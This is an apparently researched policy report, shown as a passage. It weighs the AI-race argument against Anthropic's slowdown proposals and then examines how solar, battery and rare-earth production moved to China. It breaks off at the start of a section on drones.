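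The plan's weakest point is that it depends on a lead of uncertain size. If the lead is six months and American developers slow down by a year, Chinese projects end up six months ahead by Amodei's own reasoning. He wants a year or two, so a short lead would not be enough, and the rest would have to come from export controls or an agreement with China. Embedded evaluators largely avoid this problem because watching a company's work need not delay it much. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which defends a slowdown in the United States alone, adds that companies could use the compute they free up for safety research or for serving customers with existing models.

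It is also unclear what being ahead in AI means. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities Amodei means and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. One country could have the best model at mathematics while the other has more AI in its factories and vehicles. Shultz objects that Amodei gives no evidence for suggesting that Chinese developers would neglect the risk of losing control.

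Anthropic would profit from some of these policies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. A limit on everyone's pace tends to preserve the current ranking. Export controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that in July 2026 the company called for tighter controls and complained that those rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Shultz regards distillation as a commercial worry that Amodei presents as a threat to national security.

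Some of Anthropic's positions cost it money. It refuses to serve customers majority-owned by companies based in China, wherever those customers are, and Amodei's stance on liability leaves it open to lawsuits. A company's interest in a policy is a good reason for lawmakers to seek evidence from people without a stake, especially on distillation, though it does not make the policy wrong.

Like Trump, Chinese state media and European governments rejected the September essay. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese state media called it an American strategy of containment, and that European governments said halting AI was not an option. Yet Amodei reports that a later White House accord with AI companies encouraged steps like his embedded evaluators, and that Washington and Beijing set up a hotline for AI incidents. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario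 Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks even Anthropic's standard of safety is "woefully inadequate", so a race to match it would not make AI safe enough.

### Whether the race is real

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, rejects the framing that Amodei accepts. Abiri places his 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, among the works that dispute the idea of a zero-sum AI arms race. In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors published a paper on technology companies as "power brokers" in the supposed race.

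Part of the case for keeping safety rules is that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Alexander reaches a similar view, although he accepts the race. He reasons that if Chinese leaders believed in superintelligence, they would not be so relaxed about American models that are a year or two ahead.

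Another argument is that talk of a race can itself feed one. American officials worried about misuse of AI in general in 2021 and 2022 and then focused on China, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. Sweeping export controls followed in October 2022. Each side can read the other's precautions as proof that it is racing. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning that if Beijing believed American companies were close to a decisive advantage, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work while it still could. Rendall and colleagues also expect a race to weaken safety practices and the rules that protect them.

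In Abiri's view, the race narrative also serves the people who promote it, because it frees companies from oversight and gives politicians a simple message. Companies were using it before the current AI boom. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

The usual reply is that Chinese firms will compete whatever Americans say. Xi Jinping told senior officials in October 2018 to "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies, four years before the American export controls. Moonshot AI needs customers and would have built Kimi K3 even if nobody in Washington had mentioned a race. People who benefit from the race narrative may still be right. As Abiri acknowledges, outsiders cannot see Beijing's internal debates, so inferences about China's aims from public statements may be wrong, and those aims could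 change.

Chinese competition does not show that there is a race to superintelligence, though. Companies from both countries compete for customers in many industries without either government treating the result as a matter of national survival. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, a safety rule might still cost American firms some sales, but the threat of permanent defeat would not be a reason to drop it. If he is wrong about China's aims, or they change, the case for keeping the rules would have to rest on the other arguments.

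### Points in dispute

The two camps agree on more than their speeches suggest. Trump and Johnson accept some rules, and Alexander and Amodei agree that there is a rivalry. The camps disagree on five points.

1. *What moved the earlier industries.* Supporters of looser rules blame regulation for much of what the United States and Europe have lost. Bradford and Abiri point to capital, labour and the design of rules. The dates, prices and subsidies in solar panels, batteries and drones can show which explanation fits each industry.
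2. *Whether AI resembles them.* A solar manufacturer becomes cheaper by making more panels, and much of that skill stays in its factories. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and a competitor can learn from a closed one by distillation. But data centres, like factories, cost a great deal and stay where their owners build them.
3. *What safety rules cost.* Alexander's 1% is for testing and disclosure at the largest developers. OpenAI's complaint is about many different state laws at once, and a speed limit would cost time more than money. People who quote one of these costs as the price of "regulation" are often answering someone who means another.
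4. *How long a lead lasts.* If rivals catch up within months, dropping a rule gains little that endures, and Amodei has little room to slow down. If early success compounds, as it can in manufacturing, even a short delay could be expensive.
5. *Whether a lead is worth the risk.* Amodei and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent both think that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous, yet Amodei would give up some speed for safety. Rendall and colleagues fear that a race could end with nobody in control of the most capable systems, whichever country built them. People who agreed on every fact about costs and leads could still disagree here, because they would weigh a rival's victory differently against an accident that harms everyone.

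## Why solar manufacturing moved to China

American engineers invented the modern solar cell, but Chinese factories now make most of the world's solar panels. The industry is a good test of the relocation premise because researchers have estimated, in cents per watt, how much different factors contributed to making Chinese panels cheaper.

### The four production steps

A standard solar panel takes four steps to make. Chemical plants first refine silicon into polysilicon, an extremely pure form of the element. Other plants melt the polysilicon, grow it into crystals called ingots, and slice these into wafers little more than a tenth of a millimetre thick. Cell factories then treat the wafers so that they turn light into current, and add silver contacts to carry it. Finally, assembly plants wire the cells together and seal them behind glass to make the finished panel, called a module. The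 steps can happen in different countries because wafers and cells cost little to ship.

In 2021 China had more than 80% of the world's manufacturing capacity at every step of solar panel production, more than double its share of world demand, according to the International Energy Agency's *Special Report on Solar PV Global Supply Chains* (2022). By 2024 Chinese factories made more than 90% of the world's polysilicon, wafers and cells, and about 85% of its modules. Germany, the United States and Malaysia made most of the remaining polysilicon, while Southeast Asia and India made most of the other cells and many of the other modules.

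The world has far more solar factories than it needs. In 2025 they could have made over 1,230 gigawatts' worth of polysilicon and wafers and 1,260 gigawatts of cells, but manufacturers shipped only about 706 gigawatts of modules, according to TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025*. China, which exported almost everything it made during its rise as a manufacturer, has also become the main customer. IEA PVPS's *A Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2025* (2026) estimates that it installed about 60% of the world's new capacity in 2025.

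### How the lead changed hands

Bell Laboratories demonstrated the first practical silicon solar cell in New Jersey in 1954. American firms sold cells for satellites and remote equipment and still made nearly half of the world's output in the mid-1990s. Japan then overtook them. Its government began to subsidise rooftop panels in 1994, and by 2004 firms such as Sharp and Kyocera made about half of the world's cells.

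Germany created the first very large market for solar panels. A 2000 law required grid companies to buy solar electricity at a guaranteed price for 20 years, and a 2004 revision raised the price for rooftop solar power above 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, several times the cost of ordinary power. German manufacturers grew quickly, and Q-Cells became the world's largest cell maker in 2007. But the guarantee covered electricity from any panel, including those made abroad.

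China made about 1% of the world's solar cells in 2000. Suntech, its first large solar company, started in the city of Wuxi in 2001 and listed its shares in New York in 2005. By 2008 China was the largest producer. By 2011 most modules were installed outside the region that made them. *Assessing the drivers of regional trends in solar photovoltaic manufacturing* (Goodrich, Powell and colleagues, 2013) reports that Europe installed 70% of the world's modules in 2011 and shipped 7%, while China installed 9% and shipped 63%. The United States installed 6% and shipped 3%.

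The timing fits poorly with the idea that regulation drove solar manufacturing out of the United States. The main American laws on air pollution and hazardous waste date from the 1970s, and American firms still led the industry two decades later. They first lost the lead to Japan, which also had strict pollution laws. In each case, production grew where a government had provided funding or helped create demand.

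Few solar factories moved to China. Goodrich and colleagues report that companies operating or headquartered in China had more than 99% of their capacity there, and that few foreign manufacturers had opened plants in the country during the previous decade. Companies with American operations or headquarters, however, had over 90% of their capacity outside the United States. First Solar, for example, was based in Arizona but built most of its early capacity in Malaysia. The United States therefore lost ground both to foreign rivals and because its own firms built elsewhere. *Expanding the Photovoltaic Supply*, a report from the US government's renewable energy laboratory (NREL), found that the United States had lost about 80% of its world market share in polysilicon, cells and modules over the previous decade.

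### The cost gap in cents per watt

Goodrich's team, from the same laboratory and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked why a company choosing a site in early 2012 would have picked China. They modelled a typical factory in each country, step by step from wafer to module, and calculated the lowest selling price that would give its investors an adequate return. The American factory needed $1.19 per watt and the Chinese one $0.91, a gap of 28 cents. The team modelled the Chinese factory as four times as large, to match the difference they saw between real plants.

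The table shows their estimate for each cause. A negative number is a disadvantage for the Chinese factory.

| Cause | Chinese advantage, cents per watt |
|---|---|
| Cheaper labour | 7 |
| Higher expected inflation | −5 |
| Higher return demanded by shareholders | −3 |
| Cheap land, buildings and electricity from provinces | 4 |
| Tax holidays | 1 |
| Cheaper loans | 1 |
| Larger factory | 8 |
| Cheaper materials from nearby suppliers | 6 |
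| Cheaper Chinese equipment | 9 |
| **Total** | **28** |
| Safety and environmental rules | no estimate |

The inflation figure is the amount that makes labour, inflation and shareholders' returns add up to the researchers' subtotal of −1 cent. Cheap labour, the usual explanation, therefore gave China no net advantage once inflation and shareholders' returns are included. The researchers attribute 82% of China's advantage to scale and suppliers and 18% to direct government support.

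The causes add up to the whole gap because the researchers calculated the gap from them, so the total does not show that rules had no effect. A cost they left out, such as treating waste water, could not appear as a remainder. They did check the model against the costs that a leading manufacturer had reported, which would probably have revealed a very large missing cost. They chose the 50% discount on Chinese equipment because it best matched reported investment in Chinese factories, but the true discount varied from nothing to 90%, so the 9 cents is uncertain.

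Rules could also account for part of the gap in other rows. Goodrich and colleagues suggest that a more favourable regulatory climate may have helped Chinese firms expand quickly, in which case rules would explain part of the 8 cents for scale. Suppliers with lower environmental costs could have contributed to the 6 cents for materials. Even if rules explained all of both rows, which nobody has shown, the Chinese factory would still have been 14 cents cheaper, or about 10 cents after the cost of shipping the module to the United States.

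The researchers thought the United States could close the gap, because most of it came from scale and suppliers. In their forecast, with better technology, factories of equal size and equal government support, China's advantage fell below 4%, less than the cost of shipping. Instead, China kept adding factories, and its share of the world's cell production passed 80% in 2021. Solar supports the idea that early volume is hard to catch up with, but that volume came from customers and cheap finance.

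The IEA's cost comparison ten years later gave similar results. It put the cost of a module, before subsidies, transport, taxes and profit, at 24 cents per watt in China and 33 cents in Europe. American costs were about 20% (roughly 5 cents) above China's. The IEA attributes the differences to energy, labour, equipment and overheads. It does not list the cost of complying with rules separately, but that would fall mostly under equipment and overheads. It also reports that European and American machinery cost three to four times as much as machinery from China and Southeast Asia.

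### What Chinese subsidies bought

The 18% for direct support leaves out a subsidy's later effects. A low-cost loan in 2008 might take only a cent off the price of a panel, but it could also pay for a larger factory that bought materials at a discount. Chinese state banks offered the industry grants and low-cost loans from the mid-2000s, according to *China's domination over global solar PV supply chain*, from the trade publication REGlobal.

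In *Ray of Hope?*, Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues (2025) measured these wider effects. They searched a database of Chinese laws and regulations for solar subsidies by city governments and found 78 policies, the first in 2007. By 2020, 43 of China's 358 cities had adopted at least one. Some policies paid people to install panels, while others paid firms to produce them or to do research.

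Cities that already had promising solar firms were more likely to subsidise them, so simply comparing cities with and without subsidies would mislead. The economists instead grouped cities that began subsidising solar in the same year and compared each group with a weighted average of cities that never did. They chose the weights so that the average's earlier trend matched the group's, then measured how far the two diverged.

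Solar firms in subsidised cities filed about 64% more patents, or 8.4 more a year in an average city. Their revenue, exports and production capacity also rose, and the gains lasted at least a decade. Production and research subsidies had large effects, but subsidies for installing panels did little for local manufacturers because buyers could order panels from another city.

Some of these gains could have come at the expense of other Chinese cities, so the economists built a model of the whole country and ran it with and without the subsidies. They concluded that the subsidies explain 38% of the industry's revenue growth and about half of the fall in prices. Each dollar of subsidy brought Chinese citizens $1.65 in benefits, not counting the benefit to the climate.

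These results depend partly on the model. The policy documents rarely gave enough information to measure consistently how much each city paid, so the economists inferred the size of the subsidies from their effects. They also could not reliably tell when subsidies ended. The study compares Chinese cities with one another, so it does not show how much business the subsidies took from American or European factories. In July 2026 Banares-Sanchez and colleagues still listed the effect on the rest of the world as a next step. The half of the price fall that subsidies do not explain could have other causes, such as German demand, technical progress elsewhere and, in principle, lax rules.

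### Polysilicon waste and cheap electricity

Weak rules most plausibly helped China in polysilicon. The usual process leaves several tonnes of silicon tetrachloride for each tonne of polysilicon. This toxic liquid gives off hydrochloric acid in damp air. A plant can turn it back into raw material, but the equipment is expensive and takes time to get working properly. In 2008 *The Washington Post* reported that a polysilicon plant in Henan province was dumping the liquid on land near a village. In 2011 residents of Haining, in Zhejiang province, protested outside a factory of the panel maker JinkoSolar over pollution they blamed for killing fish.

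A limit on such dumping applies at the production site, so a producer in a country with lax enforcement avoids the cost. Suppose, for illustration, that dumping saved $10 per kilogram of polysilicon. Panels at the time needed about 6 grams of polysilicon per watt, so the saving would have been 6 cents per watt, as much as the whole discount on materials in the table. The saving would be much smaller today, because panels need far less silicon and large plants recycle the liquid. *Solar PV Supply Chain Cost Tool* (Ayres and Gilmanova, 2026), written for the International Renewable Energy Agency, leaves waste treatment out of its cost model because of the treatment's "minimal impact on overall costs", but this judgement is about modern plants and the paper gives no figure for it.

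But dumping cannot explain China's lead in the other three steps. Chinese wafer makers bought much of their polysilicon abroad, and imports were still close to half of the country's supply in 2011. Dumping in Henan did not lower the cost of a wafer made from American or German polysilicon. In 2008, polysilicon was so scarce that producers could charge many times their costs, so a Chinese plant that saved money by dumping waste probably kept most of the savings as profit, though it could have used that profit to expand.

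China then tightened the rule, requiring plants from 2011 to recover at least 98.5% of the silicon tetrachloride in their exhaust gases. Many small plants closed, but China's share of world polysilicon production still rose from about a third in 2011 to more than 80% a decade later. The lax years may have given some polysilicon firms a head start that the later rule could not undo, as supporters of looser rules could argue, but Chinese module makers already led the world by then.

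Electricity accounts for over 40% of the cost of making polysilicon. The IEA puts the cost of polysilicon in China at about 4 cents per watt of panel, so electricity comes to about 1.6 cents. Chinese plants paid almost 30% less for power than the world average for industry. At the average price, they would have spent about 0.7 cents more per watt. Part of this advantage comes from coal, which supplies more than three-quarters of the electricity in Xinjiang and Jiangsu. Stricter limits on coal emissions would have reduced the advantage.

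American polysilicon cost nearly 20% more to make than Chinese polysilicon in the IEA's comparison, because of labour, overheads and equipment. Cheap power doesn't explain the American decline, since large industrial users in the United States paid about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2023, slightly less than in China, according to REGlobal.

Trade policy did much more damage to American polysilicon producers. The United States imposed duties on Chinese solar cells in 2012, after finding that Chinese firms received subsidies and sold below fair value. China responded with duties of up to 57% on American polysilicon, which cut producers off from their largest customers. Hemlock, a Michigan company, abandoned a new plant in Tennessee that had cost about $1.2 billion, and in 2019 REC Silicon stopped production at its plant in Washington State. Between 2015 and 2019, a worldwide glut pushed prices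 down to around $14 per kilogram, and producers in Europe, Japan and South Korea also lost money.

### American factories after 2022

The United States has since tried to bring solar factories back with tariffs and then subsidies, and the results help test whether its rules were keeping them out. After it extended its tariffs to panels from most countries in 2018, several foreign firms opened American assembly plants. But by 2022 the country could assemble only about 8 gigawatts of modules a year and had no working factory for silicon wafers or cells.

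The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 added a tax credit for every unit a factory sells. It pays 7 cents per watt for assembling a module, 4 cents for a cell and roughly 5 cents for a wafer. American assembly capacity passed 50 gigawatts by early 2025. Two companies had begun making silicon cells by then, and a wafer factory opened in Michigan later that year. Federal hazardous waste and workplace safety laws for these factories stayed largely the same.

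The subsidy was far larger than any likely cost of those laws. The 7 cents for assembly alone exceeded the 5-cent gap between American and Chinese costs in the IEA's comparison, and TaiyangNews reports a world price of 9 cents for a finished module in 2025. The return of manufacturing therefore shows that the laws did not prevent American production, but they may still have raised its cost.

Assembly also came back much faster than the earlier steps. By late 2025 the United States could assemble about 60 gigawatts of modules but make only about 3 gigawatts of silicon cells, so most of its panels contained imported cells. Rules may account for some of the delay, since cell factories need more permits and use dangerous acids and gases that assembly plants mostly do not.

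Cost is a simpler explanation than strict safety rules for most of the move to China. In the model by Ayres and Gilmanova, a module made entirely in Germany costs 28.4 cents per watt, and one assembled there from Chinese cells costs 15.0. Importing Chinese cells also saves 6.5 cents per watt in India and 5.6 in Viet Nam, where few people blame strict safety rules for high costs. Assembly needs the least capital, labour and electricity of the four steps in making solar modules. When the American company CubicPV cancelled a planned wafer factory in 2024, it cited a collapse in wafer prices and rising construction costs.

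In July 2025, Congress kept the credit for solar manufacturers at its full rate until the end of 2029, with a phase-out by 2033, but barred companies with close ties to China from claiming it. It also cut short the credits for customers. To qualify, a solar farm must have started construction by 4 July 2026 or enter service by the end of 2027. Assembly capacity still grew in the second half of 2025, and it exceeds the roughly 43 gigawatts of panels the United States installed that year. Because many projects qualified before the deadline, any fall in orders will take time to reach the factories.

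## Why batteries and mineral processing moved to China

Chinese factories made more than 80% of the world's battery cells in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026*. As with solar panels, researchers in North America did much of the early work and China built most of the factories. Batteries and the motors they drive also depend on mining and refining, which produce toxic waste. The evidence that rules drove industry abroad is stronger for mining and refining than for cell making.

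### Lithium iron phosphate and A123

A lithium-ion cell stores energy by moving lithium ions between two electrodes, the cathode and the anode. The cathode material affects the cell's cost more than any other component. In the 1990s John Goodenough's group at the University of Texas at Austin found that lithium iron phosphate (LFP) works as a cathode. LFP is cheap because it needs no nickel or cobalt, and it is less likely to catch fire than the alternatives. It conducts electricity poorly, but researchers in Montreal solved this by coating the particles with carbon.

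UT Austin's *The University of Texas at Austin Announces Agreement for Rechargeable Battery Patents* (2011) describes an agreement with Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public electricity company, over the university's patents on lithium iron phosphate (LFP) batteries. Manufacturers outside China generally needed a licence to make these batteries, but Chinese firms made them for their home market without paying for one. *Why LFP batteries are poised to bring down entry-level EV prices* (2022) attributes this to an agreement with the patent holders, though the Chinese authorities had also declared an important Canadian patent invalid in 2011. Key patents elsewhere expired only in 2022, according to Shoosmiths' *LFP patents expired* (2025). Chinese makers therefore had a decade of practice with a chemistry that now accounts for over 55% of the batteries in new electric vehicles. The patents held back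 production outside China, but they are not safety rules.

A123 Systems, which researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped found in 2001, was the main American attempt to build a lithium iron phosphate (LFP) battery industry. It fought Hydro-Québec and the University of Texas in court before taking a licence, EnergyTrend reports. The company first made cells in Asia, then opened factories in Michigan in 2010 with the help of a $249 million federal grant. In early 2012 it had to replace defective batteries from Michigan at a cost of more than $50 million. Fisker, a carmaker and one of its main customers, stopped production later that year. A123 filed for bankruptcy in October after drawing about half of the grant. Wanxiang, a Chinese maker of car parts, bought most of the business for about $257 million.

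Safety rules played no visible part in A123's failure. Americans bought only about 50,000 plug-in cars in 2012, so the company had too few orders to cover the cost of its early mistakes. The grant paid for factories but did little to increase demand for their batteries.

### How a factory makes a cell

A factory mixes the cathode material into a paste, coats it onto aluminium foil, dries it and presses it to an even thickness. It does the same with the anode material, usually graphite, on copper foil. Machines then cut the foils, stack or wind them with a thin separator between them, and put them in a case. Moisture ruins the cells, so much of this work happens in very dry rooms. The factory adds the electrolyte, charges each cell slowly for the first time, and stores the cells for days or weeks to find faulty ones.

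Large production volumes spread the cost of the coating lines, dry rooms and charging equipment over more cells. Experience also matters because engineers must adjust hundreds of settings, and tiny impurities can spoil a batch. *Drive Down the Cost* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tesla and Panasonic's factory in Nevada scrapped 80–90% of its cells after it opened in 2017 and took years to reduce this to 15%.

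If a factory recovers nothing from its scrap, the cost of a good cell is

cost per good cell = cost per cell started ÷ share of cells that pass

If a factory scraps 85% of the battery cells it starts, each good cell costs as much as making 6.7 cells, compared with 1.2 if it scraps 15%. The IEA estimates that more than 90% of a factory's cells must pass for it to compete today, and that most new plants can take more than five years to approach their planned output.

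### What Chinese policy did

China began subsidising electric buses, taxis and other public vehicles in pilot cities in 2009 and extended the subsidies to some private buyers in 2010. In 2014 it exempted electric cars from purchase tax. The subsidies created customers for BYD and CATL in particular. BYD had started by making phone batteries and later built its own cars. CATL, founded in 2011, grew out of a company that made batteries for electronics.

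In 2015 China's industry ministry began publishing a list of approved battery makers. From January 2016 an electric car qualified for the purchase subsidy only if its batteries came from a company on the list, and every company on it was Chinese. LG and Samsung of South Korea had opened battery factories in China only months earlier, but the list excluded them because of who owned the factories. The share of electric car models in China with Chinese batteries rose from under 70% in 2016 to nearly 90% in 2019. China abolished the list in June 2019 and cut the subsidies, which it ended in 2022. According to *Why China Succeeds* (2026), the Korean firms returned but could no longer displace the leading Chinese battery makers.

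Barwick and colleagues tried to separate the effects of subsidies, experience and the list. Battery costs are trade secrets, so the economists inferred them from the prices of electric cars in 13 countries between 2013 and 2020, estimating how much of each price was profit for the carmaker and the battery supplier. Efficient firms tend to sell more, which could make the effect of experience look larger than it is. To avoid this, the economists used differences in subsidies between countries and car models, which gave some suppliers more orders for reasons unrelated to their efficiency.

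In the revised version of the study, a supplier's costs fell by 9.2% each time its total output doubled. *It's Not Just Subsidies*, a summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, attributes 42% of the fall in battery costs over the period to this gain from experience, and another 34% to technical progress across the industry. Subsidies alone would have raised worldwide sales of electric cars by 28%, and experience alone by 95%. Together they raised sales by 204%, because each subsidised sale made later batteries cheaper.

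The estimates depend on the model. An earlier version, from January 2025, put the learning rate at 7.5%. Both figures are well below Wright's 20% for aircraft. At 9.2%, a lead of two doublings would leave an early starter's costs at 82% of a late starter's, compared with 64% at Wright's rate. A late starter would still be at a disadvantage, but experience alone would take much longer to produce a decisive lead.

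The list moved orders from Japanese and Korean suppliers to Chinese ones that were less efficient at the time. The economists estimate that it cost other countries $7.64 billion, and that it would have harmed China too if the government had introduced it five years later, when there was less left to learn. They do not estimate the effect of safety or environmental rules. But the Korean factories in China operated under the same rules as CATL and BYD, so lax rules cannot explain why the Chinese firms overtook those factories.

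### The cost gap today

Chinese companies supplied almost 75% of the batteries in electric cars sold worldwide in 2025. Their share was over half in the European Union but just over 5% in the United States, which has high tariffs on Chinese batteries. Battery packs cost 30% less in China than in North America and 35% less than in Europe. In 2022 the gaps were 20% and 25%.

Without subsidies, batteries cost up to 50% more to make in Europe and the United States than in China, according to the IEA's *Energy Technology Perspectives 2026* (2026). It attributes the difference mainly to China's more efficient manufacturing, which comes from better processes, larger scale and nearby suppliers, and partly to cheaper components. Cheap labour and energy matter less. The agency estimates that the EU could close 80% of the gap by wasting fewer cells, automating more of the work and buying cheaper materials.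 As in its solar comparison, the agency does not list the cost of rules separately.

The United States has attracted factories with subsidies, without relaxing safety law. Since 2023 it has paid manufacturers $35 for each kilowatt-hour of battery cells they make there. Manufacturing capacity in the country grew by about 50% in 2025. LG's battery business earned more than $400 million before interest and tax in 2024, but would have lost about $650 million without American tax credits.

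Money has not made up for a lack of experience in making batteries, however. Companies based in North America own over 35% of American battery manufacturing capacity, excluding joint ventures with Asian firms, but they made only about 3% of the batteries in electric vehicles sold in 2025. Northvolt, a Swedish company that raised billions to compete with Asian suppliers, went bankrupt in 2025 after struggling to produce enough good cells.

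### Rare earths at Mountain Pass

Mineral processing creates more waste than cell making. Rare earths are 17 metals with similar chemistry, and several of them go into the strong magnets in electric motors, wind turbines and missiles. A mine crushes the ore and concentrates the useful minerals. A separation plant dissolves the concentrate and passes the solution through hundreds of tanks of solvent to isolate each metal. These steps leave large amounts of salty water, and they often leave radioactive residue because the ore often contains thorium.

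The Mountain Pass mine in the Californian desert was the world's main supplier of rare earths from the mid-1960s to the mid-1980s. It piped its waste water to ponds in the desert. About 60 spills between 1984 and 1998 released some 600,000 gallons (2.3 million litres) of radioactive and other hazardous waste, according to the encyclopedia article *Mountain Pass mine*. The owner, the oil company Unocal, paid more than $1.4 million in fines and settlements and shut the separation plant in 1998 after further pipeline breaches.

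The mine still had to stop in 2002, when the tailings pond that held the mill's waste was full. The California Regional Water Quality Control Board recorded that the company stopped the mill that November to comply with a schedule for closing the pond. San Bernardino County had published a draft environmental review of the mine's expansion in December 1996 (*Notice of Availability for the Draft EIR on the Molycorp Mountain Pass*, 1996) but did not approve a 30-year permit until 2004.

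This is much stronger evidence than anything in the solar or battery cell cases, because a rule with a known date stopped a specific plant. But the mine was already losing to China. The USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, reports that Chinese production grew 40% a year from 1978 to 1989 and names cheaper Chinese supply as the primary reason for the 2002 closure. The Northern Miner's *Molycorp's Mountain Pass* dates China's lead in output to the mid-1990s, before the separation plant closed.

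USGS, the federal geological survey, found that more than 90% of the rare earths American industry needed in 1999 and 2000 came from Chinese deposits. This commonly cited figure is less useful for settling the question because it partly reflects the spills. The separation plant had already been shut for a year or more.

Supporters of looser rules can answer that Chinese prices were low because of lax regulation. In Wired (2012), the mining analyst John Kaiser said that Chinese rare earths were cheap because China accepted "lower environmental and health and safety controls". If so, Californian rules hurt Mountain Pass even before an inspector stopped any work, because its competitors did not have to pay for the same precautions. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much of the price difference this explains. State support, cheap labour and rich deposits also favoured China, where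 much of the rare earth ore is a by-product of iron mining.

The 2004 permit is a partial test because it removed a major legal obstacle. Unocal still did not restart mining. New owners bought the site in 2008, and mining resumed only after China cut its export quota by about 40% in 2010 and prices rose sharply. The new company, Molycorp, began a $1.7 billion rebuild with a cleaner processing plant.

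Prices then collapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements* gives the plant's planned capacity as 19,050 tonnes a year. E&E News' *‘Sick industry’ struggles to take on China* reports a price of about $8,000 for a one-ton batch of rare earth oxide in 2015. Selling all the output at that price would have brought in roughly $150 million a year, or 9% of the investment, before wages, chemicals and interest. Molycorp filed for bankruptcy that June and closed the mine in August. It had also struggled to get the new plant running properly. An unknown part of the $1.7 billion went to environmental equipment, so rules may have added to the debt that the company could not repay.

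MP Materials, founded in 2017, reopened the mine and at first sent its concentrate to China for separation, which kept the most difficult and polluting step out of the United States. It resumed separation in California in 2023. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of the company's shares and guaranteed it a minimum price for its main magnet materials for ten years. *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026) reports that American mines produced about 51,000 tonnes of rare earths in concentrate in 2025, far more than Molycorp had planned. The California Water Boards still regulate the mine's waste and its effects on groundwater.

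### Pollution in China

China's lead in mineral processing came with heavy environmental damage. Waste from processing around Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, filled a huge pond near farming villages. In southern China, small mines contaminated streams and soil by pumping chemicals into hillsides to wash out the metals. In 2012 the industry ministry estimated that cleaning up the mining area around Ganzhou would cost 38 billion yuan, or about $6 billion.

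China set national pollution limits for the industry in 2011 and closed many illegal mines. Wired reported that the clean-up, along with export limits, was raising prices, which supports Kaiser's point that lax controls had kept them low. Some mining later moved across the border to Myanmar, where Chinese companies could extract the ore with little supervision. Rules, rising costs and depleted deposits all contributed to the move. The separation plants stayed in China, near their customers and experienced engineers.

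Graphite, the usual anode material, has similar problems. Producers often purify natural graphite with hydrofluoric acid, which is extremely dangerous, and make synthetic graphite by heating carbon to about 3,000°C. Strict rules raise the cost of handling the acid, while cheap electricity favours synthetic production. China dominates production of both kinds, but there is no good estimate of how much of its advantage comes from weaker rules.

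### Export limits

Losing mineral processing can do more harm than losing factory jobs, because a dominant supplier can restrict sales. China began requiring export permits for some battery-grade graphite in 2023. In April 2025 it required export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets work at high temperatures. That October it announced much wider limits on five more rare earths, lithium battery materials and foreign products made with Chinese rare earths.

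China paused its October rare earth controls after a summit between Trump and Xi, and has extended the pause to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the April licences remain in force. China has also suspended stricter checks on graphite sold to the United States until 27 January, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The IEA calculates that over 70% of the electric vehicle batteries used outside China depend on Chinese cells or components.

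These limits strengthen the case for keeping some processing at home, but a government can do that without weakening pollution rules. It can guarantee prices, as the Pentagon has done, or provide cheap finance, such as the Pentagon's $500 million loan to a rare earth refiner (Stutt, 2026, *Rare-earth refiner gets $500M loan from Pentagon to build ‘Freedom Facility’*).

### Which cases pass the tests

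The claim that safety rules drove production abroad fails all four tests for battery cells. No new American rule preceded a decline, since the United States had hardly any industry to lose. Japan and South Korea have strict rules and still built large battery industries. Known differences in efficiency and component costs account for most of the gap with China, and factories opened in the United States when subsidies rose.

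Rare earths partly pass the timing test. Waste rules helped stop the separation plant in 1998 and the mill in 2002, but China had already taken the lead. The French case also gives the claim some support. A plant in La Rochelle, one of the world's largest rare earth refineries in the 1980s, stopped processing radioactive ore in the 1990s amid concern about the waste, and then bought material that other countries had partly processed. Australia's Lynas mines at home but put its separation plant in Malaysia, where costs were lower, and faced years of protests there over radioactive waste.

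For rare earths, the claim fails the other two tests, at least as an explanation for the whole decline. Nobody has shown that compliance costs were large compared with China's other advantages. Mining did not resume when the county granted the permit, and production later recovered with government support while California kept its waste rules. The most defensible conclusion is that rules sped up the closure of Mountain Pass and probably pushed some of the dirtiest work abroad, while prices did more to keep the mine shut.

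The rules that mattered applied to production sites and protected people, groundwater and wildlife near the mine. Companies escaped them by moving separation to Baotou. Rules that protect battery users apply wherever the battery is made. Lithium batteries must pass tests for heat, impact and short circuits before a company can ship them internationally, whether they come from CATL or a factory in Michigan.

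## Why drone making moved to China, and what slow flight rules did

Small drones are the best case for the claim that slow regulation makes a country lose an industry. Chinese mines had overtaken Mountain Pass before waste rules stopped its mill, but with drones the rules came first. In 2007, the United States stopped most businesses from flying drones, and DJI, a company in Shenzhen, took over the world market over the following years. American companies and researchers complained about the delay at the time, so the complaint was not invented afterwards.

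A country's flight rules apply to drones flown there, wherever they were made, so a company can't avoid the rules by moving its factory abroad. The rules can still hurt domestic makers, because businesses that aren't allowed to fly drones don't buy them. The rules can also push test flights abroad.

### The rules and the market side by side

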